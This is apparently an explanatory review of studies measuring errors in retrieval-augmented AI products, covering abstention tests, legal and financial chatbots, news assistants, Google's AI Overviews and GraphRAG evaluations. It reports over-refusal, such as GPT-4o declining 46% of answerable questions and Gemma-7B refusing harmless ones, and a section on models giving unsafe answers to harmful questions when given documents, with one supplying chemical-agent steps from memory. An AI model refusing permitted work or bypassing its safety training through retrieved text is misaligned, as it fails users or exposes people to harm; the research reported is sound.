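The products also received different instructions. The researchers told OpenAI's and Google's products to rely on the documents and gave them a phrase to use when declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's product did not receive this instruction because its platform does not accept instructions with each request, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. It still declined most often, while Google's product, despite the instruction, answered 53 times out of 54. The products also used different models, so the study cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the search.

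Judging by the logs, the products' errors may differ partly because their searches returned passages at different rates. CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer in 289 trials where the documents contained the answer, about 10% of such trials, and in 258 of the 289 its search had returned no citations. Google's search attached passages to practically every request, and the model nearly always answered. Attached passages did not indicate that an answer was right. When the documents covered the question, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Google's wrong answers had passages attached.

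### Setting a price on wrong answers

Ordinary accuracy treats a wrong answer and a refusal alike, so a system can only gain by guessing. Do Rosario and colleagues instead gave 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If a system's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is above 0.8, so under this rule a system should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. With a penalty of *k* points instead of 4, the threshold is k/(k + 1), so a penalty of 1 sets it at 50% and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

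The researchers also deducted 4 points for any answer to the 18 uncovered questions, even a true one, so their score partly measures grounding. OpenAI's product scored 0.862, Google's 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.767, and chance could explain the gap between the last two. OpenAI's product ranked first at every penalty the researchers tried. Google's was a close second at a penalty of 1 and last at a penalty of 9.

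The right penalty depends on the harm a wrong answer would do. A housing association might set it at 1 for questions about bin collection and well above 9 for questions about gas leaks. The products' instructions did not include the scoring rule, so the scores describe how the products behaved under those instructions, not how well they could adjust to a given threshold.

### A larger test of unanswerable questions

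*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 700 questions that could be answered from a set of documents and 300 that could not. The documents were pages of a wiki about the video game *Minecraft* as they stood on 31 March 2025. The unanswerable questions came from pages created after that date.

One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The older pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper, which was added to the game later. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not an item in the game and would provide 0 points. The correct answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues do not count such a denial as abstention, because an item missing from old documents may still exist.

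Some models were tested both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. On average, retrieval raised correct abstention on the unanswerable questions from 17.1% to 56.4%, and accuracy on the answerable ones from 24.3% to 68.5%. Even with retrieval, the models denied that the item or feature existed in 13.8% of their responses to unanswerable questions, and gave some other unsupported answer in roughly 30%.

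Correct abstention with retrieval ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning. Larger models were more accurate on answerable questions, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with abstention. Gemini 3 Flash, the model in the Google product that CustomGPT.ai tested, correctly abstained on 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, but in the CustomGPT.ai study it had declined once in 54 trials. The questions probably explain part of the difference, since the model could answer many of that study's questions from its training and was unlikely to be able to do so here. The search and the instructions also differed, so a buyer cannot assume that a model will decline as often in one product as in another.

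More elaborate retrieval made abstention worse. When Thakur and colleagues let the models request up to two more rounds of searching, average correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after the first search, but after searching again it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Rewriting the search query and reranking the results also lowered abstention in all 12 models tested this way.

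Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can also make it decline answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained this way, abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

The test covers one video game, and LLMs wrote the questions and graded the responses. The LLM-generated abstention labels matched the majority label of three human annotators in 96% of 70 sampled responses.

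### Relevant passages that do not answer the question

A passage can be about the right subject and still lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. In a Google post, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), two of the researchers give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "page not found" error its number. A passage explaining that the error means a server cannot find a page is highly relevant, but it does not name a laboratory.

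Joren and colleagues found that models declined less often once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this fall is desirable, because the documents made many of the questions answerable. The trouble shows in the wrong answers. On 115 difficult questions that people had sorted by hand, these were the shares answered wrongly:

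| Model | Sufficient passages | Insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% |

Google's post reports a more extreme result for Gemma, a smaller model, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions for which the retrieved documents were insufficient. Those questions may have been harder to begin with, so the documents may not have caused the whole increase. All of these models date from 2024. In newer results from Thakur and colleagues, retrieval increased abstention on average, at least on questions that neither the documents nor the model's memory could answer.

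A product that declined whenever the passages were insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, some from memory and some by guessing between a few options. They used an automatic check for sufficient text together with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%.

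Checking a model's answer afterwards may not reveal whether the model had sufficient evidence. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) used fabricated news stories so that models could not know the answers from training. Four methods that examined the generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520 at distinguishing sufficient passages from insufficient ones, where 0.5 is chance.

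Google has since built a sufficiency check into a product. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a component that reads the retrieved text and a draft answer, lists what is missing and starts another search. Google reports that the system answered 90.1% of questions correctly on FramesQA, a set of 824 questions that often require several searches, and that it raised accuracy by up to 34% over standard retrieval on factual datasets.

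The post also says that continued searching prevents the system from guessing when the first search finds nothing. The accuracy figures do not show this, because the post reports no test on questions that the documents cannot answer. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, extra searches made guessing more common, but their system was simpler than Google's, so Google's may not behave the same way.

### Changing only the retriever

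The study of legal retrieval by Das and colleagues shows that replacing one component can change a system's error rate. It tested eight systems built from four models and two retrievers, BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which compares vectors. The questions were in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and in French about a national civil code. The answer-level error rate ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%, although all eight systems would fit the description "answers from retrieved legal texts".

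The table gives these rates for the two OpenAI models. The benchmark has 149 questions on the GDPR and 168 on civil law. A legal expert wrote another 71 on each subject.

| Model and questions | BM25 | E5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GDPR benchmark | 20.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5, civil law benchmark | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4, GDPR benchmark | 30.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4, civil law benchmark | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5, expert's GDPR questions | 22.5% | 18.3% |
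| GPT-5, expert's civil law questions | 33.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4, expert's GDPR questions | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4, expert's civil law questions | 9.9% | 8.5% |

On the benchmark, switching from BM25 to E5 sharply raised GPT-5's error rate and lowered GPT-4's. On the expert's questions, the same switch lowered the rate for both models. GPT-5 gave 3 fewer faulty answers on the GDPR and 6 fewer on civil law, which chance could easily produce, but the large increase seen on the benchmark did not recur. Someone who had tested the two retrievers with only one model, or on only one set of questions, could have picked the wrong one.

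GPT-5 with BM25 also shows how far claim-level and answer-level rates can diverge. On the GDPR benchmark, 1.5% of its claims were faulty, and its answers contained 17.9 claims on average. With independent errors, the answer-level rate would be about

1 − (1 − 0.015)^17.9 ≈ 0.24

The measured rate was somewhat lower, at 20.1% (30 of 149 answers), because faulty claims tended to occur together in the same answers. Fifteen of the 30 faulty answers contained one faulty claim, and the other fifteen contained two to five.

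Mixtral, an older open model, had a claim-level rate of 4.7% with E5, about three times GPT-5's. But its answers averaged only six claims, and its answer-level rate was 21.5%, nearly the same as GPT-5's. Sellers of the two systems would therefore prefer to quote different rates, the claim-level rate for GPT-5 and the answer-level rate for Mixtral. The answer-level rate is more useful to a lawyer who relies on every sentence, although GPT-5's longer answers also give that lawyer more correct information.

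These rates are less certain than those Magesh and colleagues obtained by grading legal answers by hand. Das and colleagues reused answers and labels from an earlier benchmark, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), which used software to extract and check the claims. The benchmark paper treats the software's accuracy on legal text as an open question and tests it separately.

The strict rates should count only contradicted claims, while the ordinary rates also count unsupported ones, so a strict rate should not exceed the corresponding ordinary rate. Yet for GPT-5 with BM25 on civil law, the strict answer-level rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate of 8.3%. The two rates are probably based on different reference texts, so readers should not treat one as a portion of the other.

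### When documents lead to unsafe answers

Retrieval can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. An LLM classifier labeled the responses as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe responses with documents than without them. The rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

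Harmful documents explain only part of the rise in unsafe responses. Two LLM judges found no harmful answer in about 95% of the retrieved sets, but Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time with those sets. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

In a sample of these responses, An and colleagues found models using harmless information in harmful ways. One model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added harmful details from memory, although they were instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not carry over well to summarising sources.

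Gemma-7B's rate of unsafe responses stayed low partly because the model sometimes failed to use the documents at all. It refused to answer 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a newer study, supports some of these findings and limits others. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions. The researchers chose the documents instead of using a retriever, so they could separate documents that contained the harmful answer from documents that were merely on the same topic. All five models gave the most unsafe responses when a document contained the answer. Ministral-3-8B gave the correct harmful answer to 26% of the questions without documents and to 91% with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer.

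With documents on the same topic but without the answer, three of the models returned to roughly their original rate of unsafe responses or below it. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher than without documents, and Qwen-2.5-7B's was clearly higher. Without documents, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. With documents on the topic, it responded that they lacked the information and then supplied steps from memory. Every model was safest with irrelevant documents, so longer prompts alone do not explain the problem.

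The two studies may disagree about safe documents partly because they define "safe" differently. An and colleagues used LLM judges to decide which documents were safe, and some that passed may have contained useful fragments of a harmful answer. The studies also used different models. Neither experiment included the input and output filters that a company might add to a finished product, so neither shows how often the product's users would see unsafe answers.

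## Retrieval systems measured in real use

Most published tests of retrieval systems, including the controlled ones above, use questions that researchers wrote or chose. Measuring a system in real use requires questions from its own users, which companies rarely release. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports one such measurement from a financial chatbot in South Korea. The researchers work at KAIST, a university, and at KakaoBank, an online bank.

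### A Korean financial chatbot

The chatbot answers financial questions from retrieved documents. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 of its responses and flagged 960 as errors. Their definition of "error" included mishandled prompt attacks (messages meant to make the system misbehave), answers that needed trimming and answers based on outdated documents. Finance experts then inspected 434 of the 960 in detail and confirmed 224 as hallucinations.

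To estimate a rate for all 2,265 responses, Cho and colleagues assume that hallucinations were equally common among the 526 flagged responses that nobody inspected in detail:

(960 / 2,265) × (224 / 434) = 0.424 × 0.516 ≈ 21.9%

They do not explain how the experts chose the 434. If the choice was random, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way. If the experts started with the worst-looking cases, the estimate is too high. The rate would be 9.9% (224 / 2,265) if none of the other 526 flagged responses was a hallucination, and 33.1% (750 / 2,265) if all of them were. Both limits assume that the 1,305 unflagged responses contained no hallucinations. Any that the assessors missed would raise the rate, so 9.9% is more reliable as a lower limit than 33.1% is as an upper limit.

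The 224 confirmed cases fall into five types. The last column applies the same extrapolation to each type.

| Type | What the chatbot did | Cases | Estimated share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Contradicted the documents or the earlier conversation | 45 | 4.4% |
| Unverifiable | Added claims that the documents do not support | 82 | 8.0% |
| Irrelevant | Answered a different question | 21 | 2.1% |
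| False acceptance | Answered although the documents lacked the answer | 65 | 6.3% |
| False refusal | Declined although the documents had the answer | 11 | 1.1% |

Invented details made up 73 of the 82 unverifiable cases, and wrong numbers made up 22 of the 45 contradictory ones. The 65 false acceptances, the failure that the controlled tests of unanswerable questions were designed to provoke, made up 29% of the confirmed cases.

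The estimate is 20.8% without the false refusals, which most people would not call hallucinations. The definition is also based on faithfulness to the documents, so it probably leaves out answers that the chatbot copied correctly from an outdated page, even though these would also mislead a customer.

Cho and colleagues call this an internal field test, so the users may have been ordinary customers or people recruited for a trial. They could release only totals because the conversations are proprietary. They also warn that the mix of errors may change with the service's settings.

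### The prepared test in the same paper

*K-FinHallu* is mainly a benchmark for software that detects hallucinations. Its 404 faithful examples are conversations based on real Korean financial documents, with GPT-4o playing both customer and assistant. To see which errors arise naturally, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash write new answers to the same questions using the same passages. GPT-5-mini graded these against the original answers and the supporting text.

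| Error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deployed chatbot (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content errors (the first three types) | 3.5% | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| False acceptance | 3.5% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| False refusal | 46.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Total | 53.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |

A seller could use this table to argue either that the prepared test was too easy or that it was too hard. The deployed chatbot made content errors about three to four times as often as the two models did in the test, but its total error rate was between theirs.

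The totals differ so much because the two models handled missing evidence in opposite ways. Judging by other results in the paper, about 52 of the 404 questions had no answer in the passages. Gemini answered 44 of these and GPT-4o answered 14, but GPT-4o also refused 186 of the roughly 352 questions it could have answered. Some of those may not be real refusals, because Cho and colleagues detected refusals by matching keywords, which a cautiously worded answer might also contain.

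It is tempting to read the gap in content errors, from 3.5% or 5.2% to 14.5%, as the cost of moving from the laboratory to real use. The comparison can't support that, because too much else changed:

- Cho and colleagues do not name the chatbot's model, which may be weaker than both of the models they tested.
- For every answerable question, the test supplied ten passages that included the right one. The chatbot had to find the right passage itself.
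- Finance experts judged the chatbot's responses, while an LLM judged the test answers. LLMs can miss errors of this kind. In the benchmark's main task GPT-5 missed 22.5% of the hallucinations that the researchers had planted, although there it did not have the reference answers that GPT-5-mini had.
- Most of the test questions came from an existing set written about the documents, which GPT-4o reworded to sound conversational. Real users do not know what the documents contain.

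To isolate the effect of real use, the operator would have to run the deployed chatbot on the prepared questions and have the same experts grade both sets of answers.

### News questions put to four assistants

Outsiders can't sample the questions a company's users ask, so they test the public product with their own questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which can search the web. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

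The journalists graded accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising. A significant accuracy issue was an error that could materially mislead the reader. They found at least one significant issue of any kind in 45% of answers, a significant sourcing issue in 31% and a significant accuracy issue in 20%. The accuracy figure is the closest to an ordinary error rate. The sourcing figure also includes answers that gave no source but may have been true.

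Sourcing also explains most of the difference between the assistants. Gemini had significant issues of any kind in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. It had significant sourcing issues in 72%, compared with 15% to 24% for the others.

An assistant could cite a correct page and still answer wrongly, or accurately repeat a source that was out of date. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion catalogue of errors, has an example of each. When a Finnish broadcaster asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died, although the page it cited named his successor, Leo XIV. When a Canadian broadcaster asked what NATO does, Copilot accurately repeated a 2023 news story's statement that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, but Sweden had since joined and the total was 32.

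The questions came from real audience searches but were not a random sample of them. The organisers picked the 30 on which the most broadcasters had published something, without trying to pick hard ones. A different 30 could have given quite a different total, because each question accounts for about 90 answers and results varied widely between questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

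Each broadcaster also told the assistants to use its material where possible, which few users would do. The broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants treat their journalism, and the graders did not penalise answers that drew on other sources. The instruction may still have caused some of the sourcing errors. After Radio France asked Gemini to use Radio France sources, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as fact when answering a question about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. The broadcasters are also not neutral, since the same report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content.

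The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reported that Reuters had asked the companies for comment. The companies do not seem to have published a detailed rebuttal of the figures. The assistants have changed since the study, and they were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the BBC's first study to 37% in this one. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the participating German broadcaster DW, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared in 2026.

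### Audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. A Gemini model writes them from web pages and links to its sources. Google argues that, because of this design, they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) set out to test that claim with searches that were trending on Google. Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, used a benchmark of difficult trivia. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of health questions, and *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used real searches about pregnancy and baby care.

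| Questions | Real searches? | What the auditors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,326 trivia questions | No | Overviews with a wrong answer | 9% |
| The same trivia questions | No | Claims that the cited text did not support | 33% |
| 55,393 trending searches | Yes, but only popular ones | Claims that the cited pages did not support | 11.0% |
| 3,611 health questions | No | Cited statements that the cited pages did not support | 43% |
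| 2,065 of the health questions | No | Overviews with an error that physicians had warned against | 22.2% |
| 1,508 searches on pregnancy and baby care | Yes | Overviews inconsistent with another answer on the same page | 33% |

None of these figures measures how often AI Overviews mislead Google users, and they differ mostly for reasons unrelated to Google.

Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model judged whether the sources supported each claim. People checked only small samples of these judgments. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose sources did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, which made the overviews harder to check.

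*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, quotes a Google spokesman who said that the study had "serious holes", that the benchmark contained mistakes, and that it "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Oumi answered the complaint about mistakes by pointing out that Gemini models' scores on the benchmark and on Google's corrected version are within about 3% of each other.

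The complaint about the questions is stronger. The article estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, or roughly 9% of five trillion searches a year. The estimate holds only if every search produces an overview and ordinary searches are as hard as the benchmark questions, which were written to be difficult. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 13.7% of their searches.

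Google's complaint has less force against Xu and colleagues, because they used searches typed by real users. They collected 7,583 overviews by running these searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An LLM, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, a page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

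The 11.0% rate of unsupported claims is probably somewhat too high. Xu and colleagues could not read cited social media posts and videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim they might have covered, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed between the search and the check, which may have made some supported claims look unsupported. But the rate is per claim, and an overview contains about 13 claims on average. At least one claim was unsupported in 58.1% of overviews.

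Trending searches are not typical either. About half of them were about sport, and rare or personal questions do not trend.

### The same product on health questions

The effect of question choice is clearest in health. Health was the best-supported subject among the trending searches, with 5.2% of claims unsupported, but Agnoli and colleagues estimated that 43% of cited statements were unsupported (95% confidence interval about 31% to 55%).

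The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by physicians. They averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search, and many called for detailed clinical knowledge. An overview appeared 96.4% of the time.

Harder questions probably explain part of the gap, since support was somewhat lower on the more complex ones. The methods also differed. Agnoli and colleagues used a small classifier from Oumi that proved stricter than human coders. It found only 47.1% of cited statements supported, which they corrected to 56.7%. They also judged whole statements, so a statement with two facts could fail because of one. They ran their searches in September, about five months after the trending searches, and Google may have changed the product in between.

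One unsupported statement appeared in an overview replying to a parent whose child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria. A general check found no factual errors in 93.4% of the overviews. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as testing a patient's blood every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days. The overview made at least one such claim in 22.2% of these cases. Among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% made such a claim, so the specific criteria caught errors that the general check had missed.

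Overviews whose citations supported them scored no better on the physicians' criteria than the rest (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews with no citations scored about the same as those with them. This is the hardest result to reconcile with Google's argument from design, because if the retrieved pages made the overviews accurate, one would expect some connection between support and accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer largely from its training, or may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards.

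I would not lean on this too heavily.

The classifier could judge only three or four cited statements per overview, and it agreed with human coders on just 81% of a sample. Measurements that rough can hide a real connection. An ablation of the retrieval step would show whether one exists.

Hu and colleagues used real searches to compare the overview with the featured snippet, an extract from a web page that Google shows among the same results. The two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but the comparison does not identify which, so the 33% is not an error rate for the overviews. Only 11% of the overviews included medical safeguards.

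### Asking the same questions every day

In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims already circulating online, and more than one repeated the misinformation (Full Fact, 2026). Full Fact chose these cases because they were false, so the results show that chatbots can repeat misinformation but not how often they do.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact's benchmark, covers ten weeks in which staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

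Full Fact describes the results as mixed, and its introduction gives no overall error rate. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Some answers presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which could mislead people about their entitlements.

Full Fact wrote the benchmark answers in advance. It also chose the 22 questions itself, so they are not a sample of what people ask. Because it repeated the questions daily, it could detect when a chatbot answered a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, which the EBU study and the audits of AI Overviews largely could not. A company that tests each question once may record a pass for a correct answer that many of its users will never see.

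## Knowledge graphs: early gains and later re-tests

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, quote the research firm Gartner as calling knowledge graphs "the perfect complement" to LLM products that need high accuracy. They tested the idea on a company database. A few months later, researchers at Microsoft tested another version on collections of documents. Both teams reported large gains. Later tests have mostly found smaller gains, and only on some kinds of question.

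### One question, two routes

Suppose an investor asks who owned NeoChip, a fictional chipmaker, just before its shares began trading.

In the first design, the facts are already in a graph, or in a database that a graph describes. The LLM receives the question and an ontology, which lists the kinds of entity in the graph and the possible relations between them. It writes a query that finds NeoChip, follows the "owned by" relation and selects the company's owner on the date of the listing. Ordinary database software runs the query and returns a name.

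The software does exactly what the query specifies, so errors come from the query or the data. The LLM's query may follow the relation backwards and return the companies that NeoChip owned, or skip a holding company that sits between NeoChip and its real owner. The graph may also be missing a sale.

The second design, GraphRAG, starts from documents. In the Microsoft version described in *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), an LLM reads the documents in chunks and writes down the entities and relationships it finds, with a short description of each. Software merges duplicates, builds a graph and divides it into clusters of closely connected entities, and the LLM summarises each cluster. In a "global" search, the LLM goes through all the summaries in batches, answers the question from each batch, scores each partial answer for helpfulness and combines the useful ones.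 A "local" search, which suits the NeoChip question better, fetches the company and its neighbours in the graph.

Extraction can put an error into a knowledge graph before anyone asks a question. Edge and colleagues illustrate extraction with a passage stating that Quantum Systems acquired NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip has just gone public. The extracted relationship is that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". The passage does not establish this, because Quantum Systems could have sold NeoChip in 2019. If asked who owned NeoChip just before it went public, an assistant using the graph would still answer "Quantum Systems", and a reviewer who checked the answer against the graph would mark it correct.

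The LLM can also miss a relationship, or a summary can leave out the date. If the software matches names exactly, it may treat "NeoChip" and "NC" as two companies. A false relationship in the graph can spoil every answer that uses it, whereas a model that misreads a passage while answering spoils only that answer.

### Questions about a company database

Sequeda and colleagues work at data.world, whose platform can present a company's database as a knowledge graph. They wrote 43 questions about insurance, such as the average time to settle a claim, and had GPT-4 turn each into a query. In one condition, GPT-4 received the definitions of 13 database tables and wrote SQL, the usual database language. In the other, it received an ontology and wrote SPARQL, a graph query language. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the result of an expert's query.

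GPT-4 was right 16.7% of the time with SQL and 54.2% with the knowledge graph, which still left 46% of the answers wrong. On questions that needed more than four tables, it was never right with SQL but was right in over a third of attempts with the graph. With the graph, it answered 31 of the 43 questions correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others.

The ontology also supplied business context, so the test did not isolate the effect of the graph. The SQL prompt contained only table definitions, which did not show, for example, that the column called "claim identifier" was not the claim number. Sequeda and colleagues concede that one could call the result predictable, since the graph version had all the context it needed.

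*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau, 2026) tested the effect of context more directly by comparing three leading models with and without a document that defined the business terms. The document, not the choice of model, accounted for essentially all of the significant variation in the results. Much of the gain that Sequeda and colleagues attributed to the graph may therefore have come from the definitions the graph contained.

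Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, re-ran 11 of the insurance questions 20 times each with newer models. They work at dbt Labs, which sells a "semantic layer". In such a layer, a company's staff define its metrics and how its data fit together, the LLM picks from those definitions, and software writes the query. The three added tables in the last column combined several of the original tables.

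| Method | Model | Original tables | With three added tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM writes SQL | GPT-4 (2023) | 32.7% | – |
| LLM writes SQL | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.5% | 90.0% |
| LLM writes SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.5% | 84.1% |
| Semantic layer | GPT-4 (2023) | 60.5% | – |
| Semantic layer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Semantic layer | GPT-5.3 Codex | 72.7% | 100% |

Newer models writing plain SQL on the original tables did better than GPT-4 had with the semantic layer. Tidier tables then added another 20 to 25 points. The benefit of a graph or semantic layer measured in 2023 is weak evidence of its benefit with a current model.

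The semantic layer still came first, and its failures were safer. On the original tables it could not answer three of the 11 questions, and it returned an error message instead of a plausible number. Ganz and Perigaud write that it "never silently returns wrong data", but that is true only if the LLM picks the right metric. If the LLM picks claims opened when the user meant claims closed, the software will correctly query the wrong metric and return the result without an error.

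The scores of 98% and 100% also overstate how well the method would work in practice. Ganz and Perigaud had an LLM create the three added tables, with instructions to make all 11 questions answerable. A company's staff will ask questions that nobody anticipated when designing the tables.

### What the first GraphRAG test measured

Edge and colleagues built GraphRAG for questions about a whole collection, such as how podcast guests see the effect of privacy laws on technology. With plain retrieval, an LLM receives only a few passages and may present them as a summary of the whole collection. The researchers used a collection of podcast transcripts and a collection of news articles, and had an LLM write 125 questions for each. A second LLM compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on several criteria.

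Global GraphRAG beat plain retrieval on comprehensiveness in 72–83% of comparisons for the podcasts and 72–80% for the news. It also won on diversity, the range of perspectives in an answer. Plain retrieval gave more direct answers.

The researchers also tested a third method, which most later accounts of GraphRAG leave out. It ran the same batch-and-combine procedure over the original text, without the graph. GraphRAG beat it by much less, with a win rate of 57% for the podcasts and 64% for the news at the best level of summary. When the researchers counted the factual claims in each answer instead of asking for a preference, the two methods did not differ significantly. Most of the gain in breadth seems to come from reading the whole collection. The graph reduced the amount of text needed per question, by over 97% with the highest-level summaries.

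None of these results is an error rate. GraphRAG's answers averaged about 32 to 34 claims, against 25 to 27 for plain retrieval, but nobody checked whether the claims were true. If the same share of claims were false in both, GraphRAG's answers would be more likely to contain an error. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing rates of fabrication would strengthen their analysis.

### How the judge changed the verdict

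In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) checked the judging method by running LightRAG, a popular GraphRAG design, twice on the same questions and having an LLM compare the two sets of answers. One set won 90% of the time. Its answers were longer and came first in the comparison.

Each of these biases was large by itself. Swapping the order of two answers could move the win rate by more than 30 points. With answers of about 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), an extra 25 tokens could produce a win-rate gap of more than 50 points. The verdict also changed when the researchers repeated the same comparison.

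Zeng and colleagues then presented each pair of answers in both orders, matched their lengths, allowed ties and repeated the whole test 25 times. LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat plain retrieval on 66.7% of questions about agriculture. In the corrected test it won 39.1%, and plain retrieval won more. Bias accounts for only part of the fall, because allowing ties reduced the number of wins and Zeng and colleagues also wrote new questions. Another graph system, FastGraphRAG, still beat plain retrieval, but by less than 10 points.

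In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) also found that an LLM judge's choice between two meeting summaries depended on their order. When GPT-4o judged which summary was more comprehensive, local GraphRAG won 97% of comparisons if its summary came first and 12% if it came second. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the gap was smaller, at 44% and 12%.

GPT-5.4 rated plain retrieval more comprehensive than global GraphRAG in 97% of comparisons, averaged over both orders. This is almost the reverse of Microsoft's result. Both results can be right, because the meeting questions concerned particular people and events, details that a high-level summary tends to drop. GraphRAG's lead on diversity varied greatly with the judge, from 91% of comparisons won with GPT-4o to 57% with GPT-5.4.

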